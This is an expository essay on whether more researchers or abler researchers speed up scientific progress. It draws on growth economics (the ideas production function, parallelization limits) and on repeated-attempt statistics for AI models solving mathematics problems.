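# Intelligence and attention as sources of scientific progress, with mathematics as the test case

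## What more intelligence and more attention mean in research

Research in a field can speed up because more people work in it or because the people working in it are more capable. People who study how science works have argued for decades about which matters more. For example, a foundation that supports mathematics might have enough money to fund either a hundred additional competent researchers or one researcher far more capable than anyone now in the field. Which would produce more new mathematics?

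One answer, named after the philosopher José Ortega y Gasset, is that science advances largely through the accumulated work of large numbers of average scientists, so the foundation should hire the hundred. *The Ortega Hypothesis* (1972), an analysis of citations in physics, suggested instead that a relatively small number of physicists produce the work on which later discoveries rest. AI companies now face a similar choice, because they can build data centers to run more copies of an existing model or train a better one. The economics blog Noahpinion argues that the extra copies could bring large productivity gains even if individual intelligence has diminishing returns.

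Research attention is working time, human or machine, whether spent on one problem or many. Intelligence here means individual capability, which is what a single researcher or AI model can solve in a given working time. The time limit matters because a mathematician who solves a problem after ten years has not shown more capability than a colleague who would have needed a month but never looked at it. The scientific return is the extra research results from a given increase in attention or capability.

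Attention grows when a field covers more problems, puts more people on the same problem, or gives each person more hours. Covering more problems is the simplest, since two people on unrelated questions rarely interfere with each other. More people on one problem tend to repeat each other's work. Trammell (2026) points out in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that two research teams could do the same work, and that two copies of the same paper are worth no more than one.

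Hours per person are the hardest to replace. A hundred people who each spend one hour on a problem may well all have the same first ideas, while one person who has spent a hundred hours on it knows why those ideas fail. As a research community grows, each member also has less time for new work. In the mathematical model of *Balancing innovation and assimilation in research communities* (2026), researchers in larger communities must stop more often to catch up with their colleagues, so new knowledge arrives more slowly per person. Economists' usual equation for research, the ideas production function, counts researchers but mostly ignores such differences in how they spend their time.

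### Why the two are hard to tell apart

A larger field contains more exceptional people by chance alone. Suppose ability follows a normal distribution (the bell curve), and a field of ten people and a field of 1,000 both draw their members at random from it. Average ability will be about the same in both, but the best person in the larger field will probably be more able than the best in the smaller one. Gwern, in *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*, calculates how far above average the best of a given number of draws should be. The last column below converts this to an IQ-style scale, with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15.

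| People drawn | Expected best, in standard deviations above average | On the 100-point scale |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 123 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 138 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 149 |
| 10 billion | 6.45 | 197 |

The best of the 1,000 in the large field will also beat the best of the ten about 99% of the time. If everyone comes from the same distribution and nobody ties, each of the 1,010 people is equally likely to be the ablest, so the chance that the ablest is in the large field is 1,000/1,010. This is true whatever the shape of the distribution.

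The large field's deeper results come from its star, but it has a star of that caliber because it has 1,000 people. An observer who traced the results only as far as the star could wrongly conclude that talent matters more than numbers. *Gender differences in SCRABBLE performance and associated engagement in purposeful practice activities* recounts Charness and Gerchak's version of this argument for chess. Even if men and women had identical distributions of ability, the ten best of 100 million men would be much stronger on average than the ten best of 50,000 women.

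Adding people is an inefficient way to raise top ability, though. Going from 10 people to 100 raises the expected best by 0.97 standard deviations, and going from 100 to 1,000 adds only another 0.73. The expected best of ten billion people, more than everyone alive, is slightly less than twice as far above the mean as the expected best of 1,000.

The calculation also assumes that newcomers come from the same pool of talent as everyone else, but in real hiring they may be better or worse. If the field has already taken the best applicants, the foundation's hundred recruits will be less talented and barely raise the level of the field's best researchers. If talented people never got the chance to enter, recruiting in the right places could raise it a lot. *Invisible Geniuses* (Agarwal and Gaule, 2020) gives a reason to take the second possibility seriously. It found that among equally talented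 contestants at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the world contest for high-school students, those from low-income countries went on to publish 34% less than those from rich ones.

Causation also runs from ability to attention. Researchers who seem able attract money, students and collaborators, which then account for part of their output. This makes the 1972 physics study hard to interpret. It found that even minor papers drew disproportionately on the work of eminent scientists, which would happen if those scientists did better work but also, to some extent, if everyone read them first. Agarwal and Gaule (2020), in the *Online Appendix* to their olympiad paper, raise the same worry about contest scores. A high score might itself build confidence or help a student get into a better school, so scores could be linked to later success even if talent played no part in producing knowledge.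 They could not test directly whether scores have such an effect, and looked at medals instead.

Lopsided output can arise even among researchers of equal ability. *Balancing innovation and assimilation in research communities* models researchers as interchangeable, yet the group at the front of the field just before the next advance numbers only about the square root of the whole community. If that group writes most of the papers in the meantime, the result looks like Price's law, the rule of thumb that the square root of a field's authors write half of its papers. A skewed publication record is therefore weak evidence of equally skewed talent. Ability may still matter, since real records tend to be more lopsided than Price's law predicts.

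Better researchers also tend to choose better problems. Research taste, the skill of picking questions and approaches worth the effort, looks like problem-solving ability in a publication list. The list can also understate ability, because someone who spends a decade on a famous conjecture and fails will look worse on paper than a weaker colleague who picked easier problems.

Problems that attract many people are often ones nobody has solved, so a chart that doesn't adjust for difficulty could show more attention going with fewer solutions. The number of people who tried a problem can also overstate how many approaches they tried. If fifty people all make the same wrong first move, they have made something closer to one attempt than to fifty. In *Solving maths won't solve intelligence*, Kucharski quotes the mathematician Terence Tao on a problem where an AI model found a trick that people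 had missed. Tao said that humans had looked at the problem but "just collectively made a slight wrong turn at move one."

### Why mathematics is a useful test

Mathematics has all of these difficulties, but it avoids some others that would blur the comparison further, mainly the effect of new equipment. A mathematician needs time, colleagues and, these days, some computing. *Open problems, open mathematics* (Auffinger 2026), a mathematician's account of a decade spent largely in conversation with people in other sciences, describes how much of biology depends on new technology. CRISPR gene editing, RNA sequencing and cryo-electron microscopy suddenly let people observe and manipulate things that had been out of reach, and whole fields can appear or die within years. When such a field takes off, the cause may be new equipment rather than more intelligence or attention.

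Other people can also check mathematical results, and computers can now do much of the checking. In the programming language Lean, the user writes both a claim and its proof as code, and the checker accepts the file only if every step follows from definitions, axioms and results already established. This catches gaps that a tired referee could overlook on page 80 of a proof. People still have to judge whether the coded claim matches the question mathematicians had in mind, and whether that question was worth asking.

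Mathematics also has lists of open problems, which are questions that mathematicians have stated precisely and that, as far as anyone knows, nobody has answered. The best known are the Millennium Prize Problems, which the Clay Mathematics Institute posed in 2000 with a $1 million prize for each. Others are obscure, including many from the twentieth-century mathematician Paul Erdős. The website Left to Solve, which invites people to set AI systems to work on open problems, listed 57,410 of them in November 2026, of which 1,939 already had a statement in Lean. A list drawn up in advance stops researchers from choosing their goal after they see their results.

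However, a list of open problems gives little information about why each one is still open. Generations of experts have failed to solve some of them, while nobody has seriously tried to solve others. A solution to a problem that experts have long worked on is evidence of high capability or a great deal of attention, whereas a neglected problem may only need someone to work on it.

Olympiads also measure mathematical ability early, years before the contestants publish anything. Everyone gets the same problems and the same time, so the contest holds attention fixed while capability varies. But it tests a rather specific kind of capability. The mathematician Daniel Litt, quoted in Willison (2025), notes that contestants spend an average of 1.5 hours on each problem, whereas high-quality research takes months or years, so a contest score cannot directly show who will still be making progress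 in the second year.

AI agents make it possible to vary intelligence and attention separately, which nobody can do with people. An agent is an AI model that works on a task over many steps by itself. Given an open problem, it might try an approach, write a program to test small cases, submit a draft proof to Lean, read the error messages and start again. Many agents can run on one model, and Trammell notes that new ones can start with identical weights, the numbers that store what the model has learned. An operator can therefore add attention while capability stays the same, or switch to a better model and keep the working time fixed.

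The copies tend to share blind spots. In Trammell's example, Einstein and Bohr together might have made faster progress in quantum mechanics than a hundred copies of Einstein.

AI results do not usually come from controlled experiments that separate the effects of intelligence and attention. In September 2026 mathematicians at OpenAI announced that 10,000 agents under their direction had settled a Millennium Prize Problem about the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. The agents found a case in which the equations "blow up", and a Lean check confirmed the result, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026). That is a great deal of attention on one question, but the agents also ran on an advanced model that the public could not use, so we cannot tell from the count alone how much of the result was due to the number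 of agents and how much to the model.

Left to Solve is close to the opposite case, with attention spread thinly across many problems. At one point in November, its front page showed 75 agents working on 71 problems. By then, agents had delivered 368 accepted Lean proofs, all within 24 hours and mostly of results mathematicians already knew. They had solved none of the open problems. One day is far too short to judge wide coverage, but judged by the number of proofs alone, it would have seemed very productive.

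### What counts as a result

Every comparison so far depends on what is counted, and that choice can determine which side comes out ahead. In the foundation example, suppose each of the hundred recruits settles two minor problems a year, while the one exceptional researcher spends five years proving a famous conjecture. After five years, the recruits lead by 1,000 theorems to 1, but the exceptional researcher has the only breakthrough.

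Binder (2026) faces this problem in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, which tries to measure AI's recent run of solutions. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with the company's Claude models, resolved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. A plain tally would give that result a tenth of the weight of the ten obscure Erdős problems that OpenAI announced as solved in October 2025. Binder concludes that any useful measure needs some notion of importance. The benchmark discussed in Epoch AI's *AI math capabilities could be jagged for a long time* accounts for importance when selecting problems, by testing models only on unsolved research problems that its makers consider meaningful.

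Judging research by citations leaves that decision to other researchers, so the result also depends on what they tend to pay attention to. *Don't follow the leader* (2023) compares superstar academics with everyone else and finds that the gap varies widely with the measure used. Superstars' papers scored 2% higher on how many different concepts they combine, 15% higher on the variety of later work that cites them, and 20% higher on the variety of work they draw on. On "innovation", the introduction of new combinations of terms, superstars scored ten times as high. But all of these measures rise with the number of papers an academic publishes, so some of that tenfold lead may come from publishing more, which is partly a matter of attention.

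Understanding is the hardest thing to count, and many mathematicians regard it as the point of mathematics. *The fall of the theorem economy* (Bessis, 2026) opens with a line from the mathematician Bill Thurston: "The product of mathematics is clarity and understanding. Not theorems, by themselves." Bessis's best theorem appeared only as an informal remark at the bottom of the last slide of a conference talk. Bessis never wrote up the proof, so a count of published theorems would leave it out.

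## How adding researchers speeds up discovery and what limits it

Economists who study growth also have trouble counting results, since nobody can list all the ideas in an economy. They usually infer knowledge from its effects. When a country produces more from the same workers and machines, economists attribute the difference to better technology and call it total factor productivity. They then relate the growth of that number to the amount of research going on. Their standard equation, the ideas production function, is:

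> growth rate of A = α × S^λ × A^(−β)

- A is the level of knowledge. The left-hand side is its growth per year, so a field that adds 2% to its knowledge each year has a growth rate of 0.02.
- S is the number of researchers at work, which makes it a measure of research attention.
- α (alpha) is a constant that converts the units and absorbs everything else that affects research, such as institutions.
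- λ (lambda) sets how strongly progress responds when more people work at the same time. A value below 1 is the parallelization penalty.
- β (beta) sets how much growth slows as knowledge accumulates. A value above zero means that ideas are getting harder to find.

The economist Paul Romer's 1990 growth model is the special case with λ = 1 and β = 0. In that model, doubling the number of researchers permanently doubles the growth rate. In 1995 Charles Jones pointed out that this did not fit the data. The number of American scientists and engineers in research and development had risen about fivefold since 1950, yet productivity growth had not risen. Jones let both exponents take other values, and much later work uses his version.

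If the rate of progress is proportional to the number of researchers raised to the power λ, ten times as many researchers make progress 10 times faster when λ is 1, 5.6 times faster when it is 0.75, and 3.2 times faster when it is 0.5. At 0.75, each researcher in the larger field contributes on average 56% as much as before. To make progress ten times faster, a field would need 21.5 times as many researchers if λ is 0.75, and 100 times as many if it is 0.5.

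### Duplication and coordination

The most obvious cause of the penalty is that people repeat each other's work. Newton and Leibniz both invented calculus, Darwin and Wallace both arrived at natural selection, and Bolyai and Lobachevsky each worked out a geometry in which Euclid's parallel postulate fails. In 1961 the sociologist Robert Merton described 264 cases, which he had studied with Elinor Barber, of scientists independently making the same discovery. Most had two discoverers, but two had nine.

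Merton's list shows that duplication happens even among first-rate scientists. But the list is not enough to estimate λ, because it omits every discovery that only one person made. A second discovery can still be useful. For example, mathematicians today use Leibniz's notation for calculus far more than Newton's.

A toy example shows how duplication produces a λ below 1. Suppose a field has 100 equally promising questions, and each researcher picks one at random and answers it. Ten researchers will answer between nine and ten different questions on average. A hundred will answer about 63, because many will pick the same question as someone else. A thousand will answer practically all 100.

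Going from ten researchers to a hundred multiplies the results by 6.6, a λ of 0.82. Going from a hundred to a thousand multiplies them by less than 1.6, a λ of 0.2. In this example, λ varies with the number of researchers per question worth asking.

The hundred researchers could answer all 100 questions if they agreed on who takes which, but agreeing takes time. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) cites Brooks's law, a rule from software engineering, for the claim that communication overhead grows with the square of team size. Ten people form 45 pairs, and a hundred form 4,950. If each colleague takes up 0.5% of a person's working time, a team of 100 does about 50 people's worth of work, and a team of 200 spends almost all its time communicating. Real organizations avoid this by splitting into groups that have little contact with each other, and mathematicians in a field coordinate even less.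 Still, S^λ rises with S for every positive λ, so it cannot represent a team that gets less done after it hires.

The economists Ekerdt and Wu argue that about half of what looks like crowding is a decline in researchers' average ability, according to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025). The ablest potential researchers tend to enter research first, so the average drops as a larger share of the population does research. If correcting for this halves the gap between λ and 1, a λ of 0.75 becomes 0.875, and ten times as many equally able researchers would make 7.5 times the progress instead of 5.6.

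That finding makes it harder to separate the effects of intelligence and attention. A λ estimated from human history partly measures intelligence, though in the equation it represents an effect of attention. MacAskill and Moorhouse infer that λ should be closer to 1 for AI researchers, since the millionth copy of a model is as able as the first. Correlated errors among the copies would lower λ.

### Harder ideas

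Crowding and difficulty both reduce results per researcher, but only crowding eases when researchers leave. It depends on how many people are working now, so if half of them left, the rest would immediately get in each other's way less. Difficulty would remain, because it depends on what the field has already found. Even a mathematician working alone would have to look beyond the easier theorems, which others proved over the last two centuries.

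Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, measured the combined decline. They divided the growth rate in various industries, products and firms by the effective number of researchers, and called the result research productivity. This measure fell sharply nearly everywhere they looked. Their best-known example is Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a computer chip. Keeping that pace now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

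Some of the 18-fold increase in chip researchers may have offset crowding rather than the growing difficulty of improving chips. With λ = 0.75, 18 times as many researchers would have made progress only 8.7 times as fast, even if chips had become no harder to improve. Crowding then explains a factor of about 2.1, and difficulty explains the remaining 8.7. With λ = 0.5, each explains a factor of 4.2. The chip industry's record is equally consistent with both values of λ.

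Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, a short commentary on an earlier version of the paper, objects to the word "harder". Ideas are getting harder to find if the standard is constant percentage growth, but "why should that be the benchmark?" This is a good objection for chips, because doubling from 1,000 transistors to 2,000 adds a thousand, while doubling from one billion to two billion adds a billion. The industry has become far more productive when measured by transistors added per researcher.

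The objection is weaker for the economy as a whole. In the equation, a given number of researchers add an absolute amount of knowledge each year proportional to A^(1−β), so they add less as knowledge grows if β is above 1. For Moore's law, β is only about 0.2, since the number of researchers grew by roughly 7% a year and chip density by 35%. But for the American economy, Bloom and colleagues estimate a β of 3.1, assuming no crowding. So even the absolute gains in productivity per researcher have been falling.

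These values of β cannot show that one field is harder than another, because they depend on the unit of progress. Tadepalli (2026) notes in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* that the level of technology has no natural units. Progress in chips can at least be measured by counting transistors, but mathematics has no comparable unit, so its β would depend on which results people chose to count.

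### Why the historical record does not settle λ

Over the twentieth century both the number of researchers and the level of technology rose fairly steadily, and this makes λ and β hard to tell apart. For growth to stay constant, the increase in S^λ has to offset the decrease in A^(−β) exactly. That happens when

> growth rate of A = (λ/β) × growth rate of S

The two growth rates therefore give only the ratio of λ to β. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) derives the same relation without assuming that research follows a power law, using only how strongly discovery responds to small changes in research effort and in knowledge. The relation is exact when growth is steady and approximate when it is nearly steady. A better-fitting curve would not give λ and β separately, because research effort and knowledge grew together.

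MacAskill and Moorhouse start from the β of 3.1, which assumes λ = 1. When they follow Bloom and colleagues in setting λ to 3/4, β drops to 2.4. The data are the same, but if crowding caused some of the decline in productivity per researcher, difficulty accounts for less of it.

The choice matters once the number of researchers stops growing steadily. Suppose the number of researchers has been growing by 4% a year and technology by 1.25%, the round numbers MacAskill and Moorhouse use. Every row below fits that history exactly. The last two columns show what happens if the number of researchers suddenly rises tenfold and then stays there.

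| λ | β that fits the same history | Immediate speed-up | Years until technology doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 times | 20 |
| 0.75 | 2.4 | 5.6 times | 25 |
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 3.2 times | 32 |

Without the tenfold rise, but with the usual 4% growth in researchers, technology would take 55 years to double. The immediate effects of the tenfold rise differ by a factor of three across the three cases, but the doubling times differ much less, because a high λ comes with a high β that soon reduces the gains. By the time technology has doubled, its growth has slowed to about 1.3% or 1.4% a year in all three cases, almost where it began. Growth then keeps falling unless more researchers are added.

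So a one-time increase in the number of researchers produces a period of faster progress and a permanently higher level of knowledge, but not permanently faster growth. The length of the faster period depends on β, and its initial speed depends on λ.

The value of 3/4 for λ is an assumption. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite work by Jones and Williams as some evidence that λ is above 0.5, and say that the effect is hard to estimate. Separating it from the effect of changing difficulty would require cases in which the number of scientists changed abruptly while the state of knowledge stayed the same. Wars, migrations and funding shocks have produced a few such cases.

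MacAskill and Moorhouse use their values for crowding and difficulty to calculate how much research effort would fit a century of technological progress into a decade. Growth has to rise from 1.25% to 12.5% a year. Because of crowding, effort must first jump 21.5-fold to reach that rate. Because of difficulty, it must then grow by 40% a year to stay there, which multiplies it by another 29 over ten years. Altogether, effort has to rise about 620-fold. In their conservative scenario, AI research effort grows ten-million-fold in the decade after it matches human effort, which would bring more than 300 years of progress at the present pace.

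### Trammell's ceiling on parallel work

That last calculation uses an exponent chosen for a world in which research effort grew by about 4% a year and applies it to a ten-million-fold increase. A power law has no upper limit, so with enough researchers it can give any speed of progress. With λ = 0.75 and β = 2.4, an economy with about 1.5 billion times as many researchers as today's would double its level of technology in ten minutes.

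Trammell argues that adding researchers cannot speed up progress without limit, using the example of a factory that wants to make robots faster or more cheaply. No number of today's engineers, using today's tools, could double its productivity in ten minutes. Someone has to find a possible improvement, install it and test it, probably several times in sequence, before the robots become any cheaper. Extra engineers cannot remove the waiting unless they have an accurate simulator of the production line, which would let them test many changes at once.

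In a footnote, MacAskill and Moorhouse consider a milder alternative to the power law, which they credit to Trammell. In this version, growth rises with the logarithm of the number of researchers, scaled so that a small increase today has the same effect as under the power law with λ = 0.75. If ideas don't get harder to find, ten million times the research effort raises annual growth from 1.5% to 19.6%, or about 13-fold. Under the same assumption, the power law gives a speed-up of about 178,000-fold.

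Historical records of small changes could not distinguish these two curves, because they have the same slope today. The difference between a λ of 0.5 and 0.75 looks minor compared with the gap between 13 and 178,000. MacAskill and Moorhouse acknowledge that their case for a century of progress in a decade is no longer clear under the logarithmic version, especially once ideas also get harder to find.

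Trammell adds a ceiling set by "parallelization technology", meaning whatever lets people or machines divide work, do it at the same time and combine the results. Software that coordinates a team of AI agents is one example, and the factory simulator would be another. In this model, useful research input is the smaller of raw research effort and parallelization technology. Adding researchers helps as usual until effort reaches the ceiling, after which more researchers add nothing unless the technology improves.

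The ceiling matters most if AI automates research, because better technology would then supply more researchers, who would produce still better technology. In the standard model, this loop can make growth accelerate without end. Under a ceiling, whether it does depends on how quickly the ceiling rises. If we measure technology in units that each take the same amount of useful effort to add, its growth rate is useful effort divided by the level of technology, A. Suppose research effort starts at the ceiling, and a tenfold improvement in technology then multiplies the available effort by 100.

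| Rise in parallelization technology | Growth rate afterwards | Trammell's case |
|---|---|---|
| 100-fold or more | 10 times as high | The ceiling never binds, and growth accelerates as in the standard model |
| 30-fold | 3 times as high | Growth still accelerates, but more slowly |
| 10-fold | Unchanged | Growth stays exponential and does not accelerate |

Automation can raise the growth rate once if research effort was already below its ceiling, even if that ceiling rises only tenfold. Growth would eventually slow if parallelization technology improved more slowly than technology as a whole.

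The factory example is convincing evidence that some ceiling exists, but it gives little indication of how high the ceiling is. Ten minutes is too short for even one round of testing, whereas ten years is long enough for hundreds, and a larger staff could plausibly learn more from each round. Trammell thinks that parallelization technology has usually kept up and that a shortage of researchers has been the tighter limit. If so, research has rarely reached the ceiling, and economists could not have observed its height in the historical record.

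A sharp cutoff is also a simplification. In the toy field with 100 questions, extra researchers became less useful gradually, and the last few still had some chance of picking a question that everyone else had missed. But the long-run result depends less on the shape of the limit than on how fast it rises. If the limit starts low but rises quickly, it delays an acceleration. If it rises slowly, it can eventually stop one, even from a high starting point.

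Mathematics suggests that the limit on how much extra researchers can speed up discovery depends on what they are trying to do. Researchers on unrelated problems need almost no coordination, but a thousand people on one conjecture may have to wait for each other if the second lemma depends on the exact form of the first. Adding researchers can therefore speed up a field overall while barely speeding up work on the problem its researchers care about most.

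AI systems would probably raise the limit on how many researchers can usefully work together, at least at first. They can share code and full experiment logs without years of training, and Trammell expects a large one-time jump in that limit when machines take over from people. After that, improving coordination becomes a research problem like any other. How fast it improves is an empirical question that Trammell says people have barely studied.

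### An abler researcher as a larger S

None of these equations has a separate symbol for ability. Economists usually include it in S by counting researchers in units of effective labor. Bloom and colleagues, for instance, divide research spending by the wage of highly skilled workers, so a scientist who earns twice that wage counts as two researchers. This is reasonable for adding up a whole economy, where differences between individuals partly cancel out, but it is a poor way to compare intelligence with attention because it assumes that one can replace the other at a fixed rate.

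The equation therefore applies the parallelization penalty even to gains that don't come from adding people. Suppose every mathematician in a field became ten times as productive overnight, with no change in headcount. The equation treats this as a tenfold rise in S, so with λ = 0.75 progress speeds up by 5.6 times. But a mathematician who works ten times as fast doesn't unknowingly repeat her own proofs, as separate mathematicians might repeat each other's. If crowding depends only on the number of separate people, progress should speed up by the full ten times. Gains in ability would then speed up progress more than equal gains in numbers, even if ability only made people faster.

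How much smarter researchers help also depends on what Trammell's ceiling limits. If it limits total effective effort, it constrains smarter researchers just as it does additional ones. If it limits how many separate workers a project can coordinate, greater ability becomes the main way to keep speeding up once the project is full. The factory probably has both limits. A brilliant engineer still has to wait for each test to finish, but may need three tests where others need thirty. Trammell lists this kind of better research taste among the ways AI could speed up research without adding researchers.

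Some problems may also be too hard for weaker researchers, however many work on them. Tadepalli gives the example of Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Under the standard equation, a large enough group of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Radford, which Tadepalli finds implausible.

Merton thought that a scientific genius does the work of a considerable number of other scientists, who would eventually have made the same discoveries. In the physicist Lord Kelvin's papers, he found at least 32 discoveries that about 30 other scientists, between them, had also made. This is good evidence that numbers can replace ability for those 32 discoveries. It isn't evidence about Kelvin's other work, because the comparison includes only discoveries that somebody else also made. The scientists who matched Kelvin were also working physicists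 and mathematicians, not first-year students.

Tadepalli replaces the single S with a list of research tasks, defining capability as the share of those tasks that AI can perform at all and efficiency as how much an AI system gets done on them with a given amount of computing. Extra copies of an AI system then cannot make up for a task that no copy can do. Within each task, though, Tadepalli acknowledges that the model still treats an AI that does the task outstandingly well as equivalent to one that does it adequately with little computing. That may be harmless for cleaning data or running a standard test, but a thousand adequate attempts to find the idea behind a difficult proof may not achieve what one good attempt would.

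## When many attempts can replace one abler researcher

Whether a thousand adequate attempts can replace one good one depends mainly on how likely each attempt is to succeed. Call that chance p, and suppose that N researchers, or N runs of an AI model, each try a problem once without influencing each other. They all fail with probability (1 − p)^N, so

> chance that at least one succeeds = 1 − (1 − p)^N

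If p is 0.001 and ten people try, together they have a 1% chance of solving the problem. A hundred people of the same ability would have a 9.5% chance, and ten people who were each ten times as likely to succeed would have a 9.6% chance. On a problem this hard, making ten times as many attempts helps almost exactly as much as raising p tenfold. This is because, when p is small, the formula is very close to 1 − e^(−pN), which depends only on the product pN.

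Once success is likely, multiplying p by some factor helps more than multiplying the number of people by the same factor. A researcher whose p rises from 0.1 to 1 will always solve the problem, but ten people with a p of 0.1 will solve it only 65% of the time, because sometimes two or three of them succeed and the extra solutions are wasted. Such duplication also helps push λ below 1 for a whole field.

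The value of p depends on how long an attempt lasts, so the formula applies only to adding more attempts of the same length.

### Problems out of reach

Any real list of open problems includes some that a given researcher could solve and some that they couldn't. Suppose that on each attempt, an AI model has a 1% chance of solving any given problem in half the list and no chance of solving the rest. A hundred attempts at each problem would solve about 32% of the list, and no number of attempts would solve more than 50%.

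The table compares this model with two better ones. The "more reliable" model has a p of 0.1 on the half of the problems the original could already solve, but still no chance on the other half. The "wider reach" model does no better than the original on the first half, but has a p of 0.001 on the second.

| Attempts per problem | Original model | More reliable | Wider reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 5% | 0.55% |
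| 10 | 5% | 33% | 5% |
| 100 | 32% | 50% | 36% |
| 1,000 | 50% | 50% | 82% |

Whether greater reliability or wider reach matters more depends on how many attempts someone can make. On a single attempt, the more reliable model looks ten times as good as the original, while the model with wider reach looks hardly any better. With 1,000 attempts, the extra reliability adds nothing, but the wider reach helps a great deal.

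Failed attempts can't show that a model's chance of solving a problem is exactly zero. If the chance is 1.2% per attempt, the model will fail all of 256 attempts about 5% of the time. At 0.5%, it will do so 28% of the time. When researchers call a problem "unsolvable" for a model, they usually mean that the model failed a few hundred times.

### Shared blind spots

The formula also assumes that attempts fail independently, but people with the same blind spot all fail on the problems in it. Trammell's comparison between a hundred Einsteins and an Einstein with a Bohr shows how much this can matter. Suppose Einstein has a blind spot for 40% of the problems in a field and solves each of the others with probability 0.9. One Einstein then solves 54% of the problems, and a hundred Einsteins solve 60%. Einstein and an equally able Bohr with an unrelated blind spot solve 79%.

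The pair does so well only because both researchers are very good. If each researcher in both groups solved problems outside their blind spots with probability 0.1 instead of 0.9, the hundred Einsteins would still solve 60%, but the pair would solve just 12%. Weak researchers therefore need many attempts before they gain as much from variety as strong ones do.

Ten thousand agents running on one model, as in the Navier-Stokes work, could all miss the same idea. When every copy fails, the model may have a blind spot, or the problem may be too hard. Giving the problem to a different model or a person is a better way to find out which than running another thousand copies. People share blind spots too, such as the wrong first move that Tao described.

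Trammell thinks this lack of variety severely limits copies of today's models. But neural networks are easier to alter than brains, so Trammell expects developers will eventually be able to build AI teams more varied than human ones. Both claims are plausible, though Trammell offers no measurements for either.

### Long proofs and checking

If each step of a 50-step proof has a 90% chance of being right, the whole proof has only a 0.5% chance of being right. Halving the error rate to 5% per step raises that chance to 7.7%, which is 15 times as high, and cutting the error rate to 1% raises it to 61%, which is 117 times as high. A modest difference in ability can therefore make a very large difference to the chance of success when the proof is long.

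A researcher who gets each step right 90% of the time would need about 180 attempts at a 50-step proof, or 9,000 steps, to have the same chance of success as one attempt by a researcher who gets each step right 99% of the time. Someone would also have to recognize the correct proof among the wrong ones. For a 500-step proof, making up the difference with extra attempts is impractical, because the 99% researcher succeeds in 0.7% of attempts and the 90% researcher in about one in 10^23.

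If the researchers can check each step before going on to the next, the 90% researcher needs an average of 1.1 tries per step, or about 56 tries for the 50-step proof, and always finishes. The 99% researcher needs about 51. Checking therefore reduces the 99% researcher's advantage from a 117 times higher chance of completing the proof in one attempt to a saving of about 10% of the work.

Lean makes much of this checking possible. An agent that gets an error message on line 30 can fix that line instead of writing 200 more that depend on the mistake. With a checker like this, an error-prone model that keeps trying can replace a more accurate one at a low price.

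But the calculation assumes that every step is about equally hard. If one of the 50 steps is the key idea of the proof, and each try at it succeeds with probability p = 0.001, that step alone takes 1,000 tries on average. If p is 0 for that step, no number of tries will finish the proof.

Lean also can't confirm that a valid step will lead to a proof. Suppose someone wants to prove that x² + 1 is greater than x for every real number x, and decides that it is enough to prove that x² is at least x. The reduction is valid, so Lean accepts it. But the new goal is false when x is one half, so the proof can't be finished this way. Testing a few numbers would reveal the problem here, but in research a mathematician may spend months on a lemma before learning that it is false, or that it is true but doesn't help prove the theorem.

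A researcher often learns whether a lemma, a definition or the overall strategy was a good choice only when the rest of the proof works. Suppose a proof needs five such choices, and a researcher makes each one correctly 20% of the time. If the researcher sees the result only at the end, success takes 3,125 attempts on average. If somebody could check each choice separately, it would take 25. Doubling the chance of a good choice to 40% would reduce the 3,125 attempts to 98. So even if proofs can be checked perfectly for validity, skill in making these choices can replace a very large number of attempts.

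### Repeated attempts by AI models

AI models are well suited to testing the formula because researchers can run the same model on the same problem thousands of times. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) gave two of Meta's Llama 3 models, now long out of date, 10,000 attempts at each problem in several sets of math and programming problems. They measured the share of problems with at least one correct attempt, which researchers call pass@k, where k is the number of attempts.

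A weak model, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, fixed 15.9% of a set of real software bugs with one attempt at each and 56% with 250. The best system at the time fixed 43% with one attempt. Five attempts per bug with the weak model also fixed more bugs than one attempt with GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for less than a third of the cost.

Brown and colleagues also plotted pass@k against the number of attempts on a logarithmic scale. Within a family of models, the curves had similar shapes, but those of better models lay further to the left. A sideways shift on this scale multiplies the number of attempts by a constant, so a weaker model could match a better one in its family by making roughly a fixed multiple of the better model's attempts. The formula gives this result if the better model's p is higher by the same factor on every problem, as long as p is small.

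The results also show that p varies widely between problems. Google's small Gemma-2B model solved 0.02% of a set of competitive programming problems in one attempt and 7.1% in 10,000. If every problem had a p of 0.0002, 10,000 attempts would have solved about 86%. Most of the problems must have had a p far below that average, possibly zero. Eight models from the Pythia family solved none of these problems in 10,000 attempts. Brown and colleagues suspected that these models had been trained on too little code.

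These figures apply only when someone can pick out the correct attempt. Lean and software tests do this automatically, but answers to ordinary math questions have no such check. On one set of math problems, the share that a Llama model solved at least once rose from 82.9% with 100 attempts to 98.4% with 10,000. The researchers also tried choosing one answer per problem without knowing which was right, either by majority vote or with a second model that scored the attempts. The best method's accuracy rose only from 40.5% to 41.4% over the same range.

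### Whether training makes new problems solvable

AI developers improve their models' reasoning partly through reinforcement learning. The model makes several attempts at a problem, a program checks the final answers, and training makes attempts like the correct ones more likely. This clearly raises p on many problems. Researchers disagree about whether it also lets a model solve problems that the original "base" model could not have solved in any realistic number of attempts. The published experiments use fairly small models, because anyone can download and retrain those.

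Yue, Chen and colleagues started the dispute with *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025), in which they gave base models, and versions of them further trained with reinforcement learning, many attempts at the same problems. The trained models did better on the first attempt, but the base models overtook them given tens or hundreds of attempts. On one set of quantitative questions, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9 percentage points more problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. On the 2024 AIME, a hard American high-school contest, the base model solved nearly every problem that the trained model solved. Yue and colleagues concluded that training made models more reliable but narrowed the range of problems they could solve.

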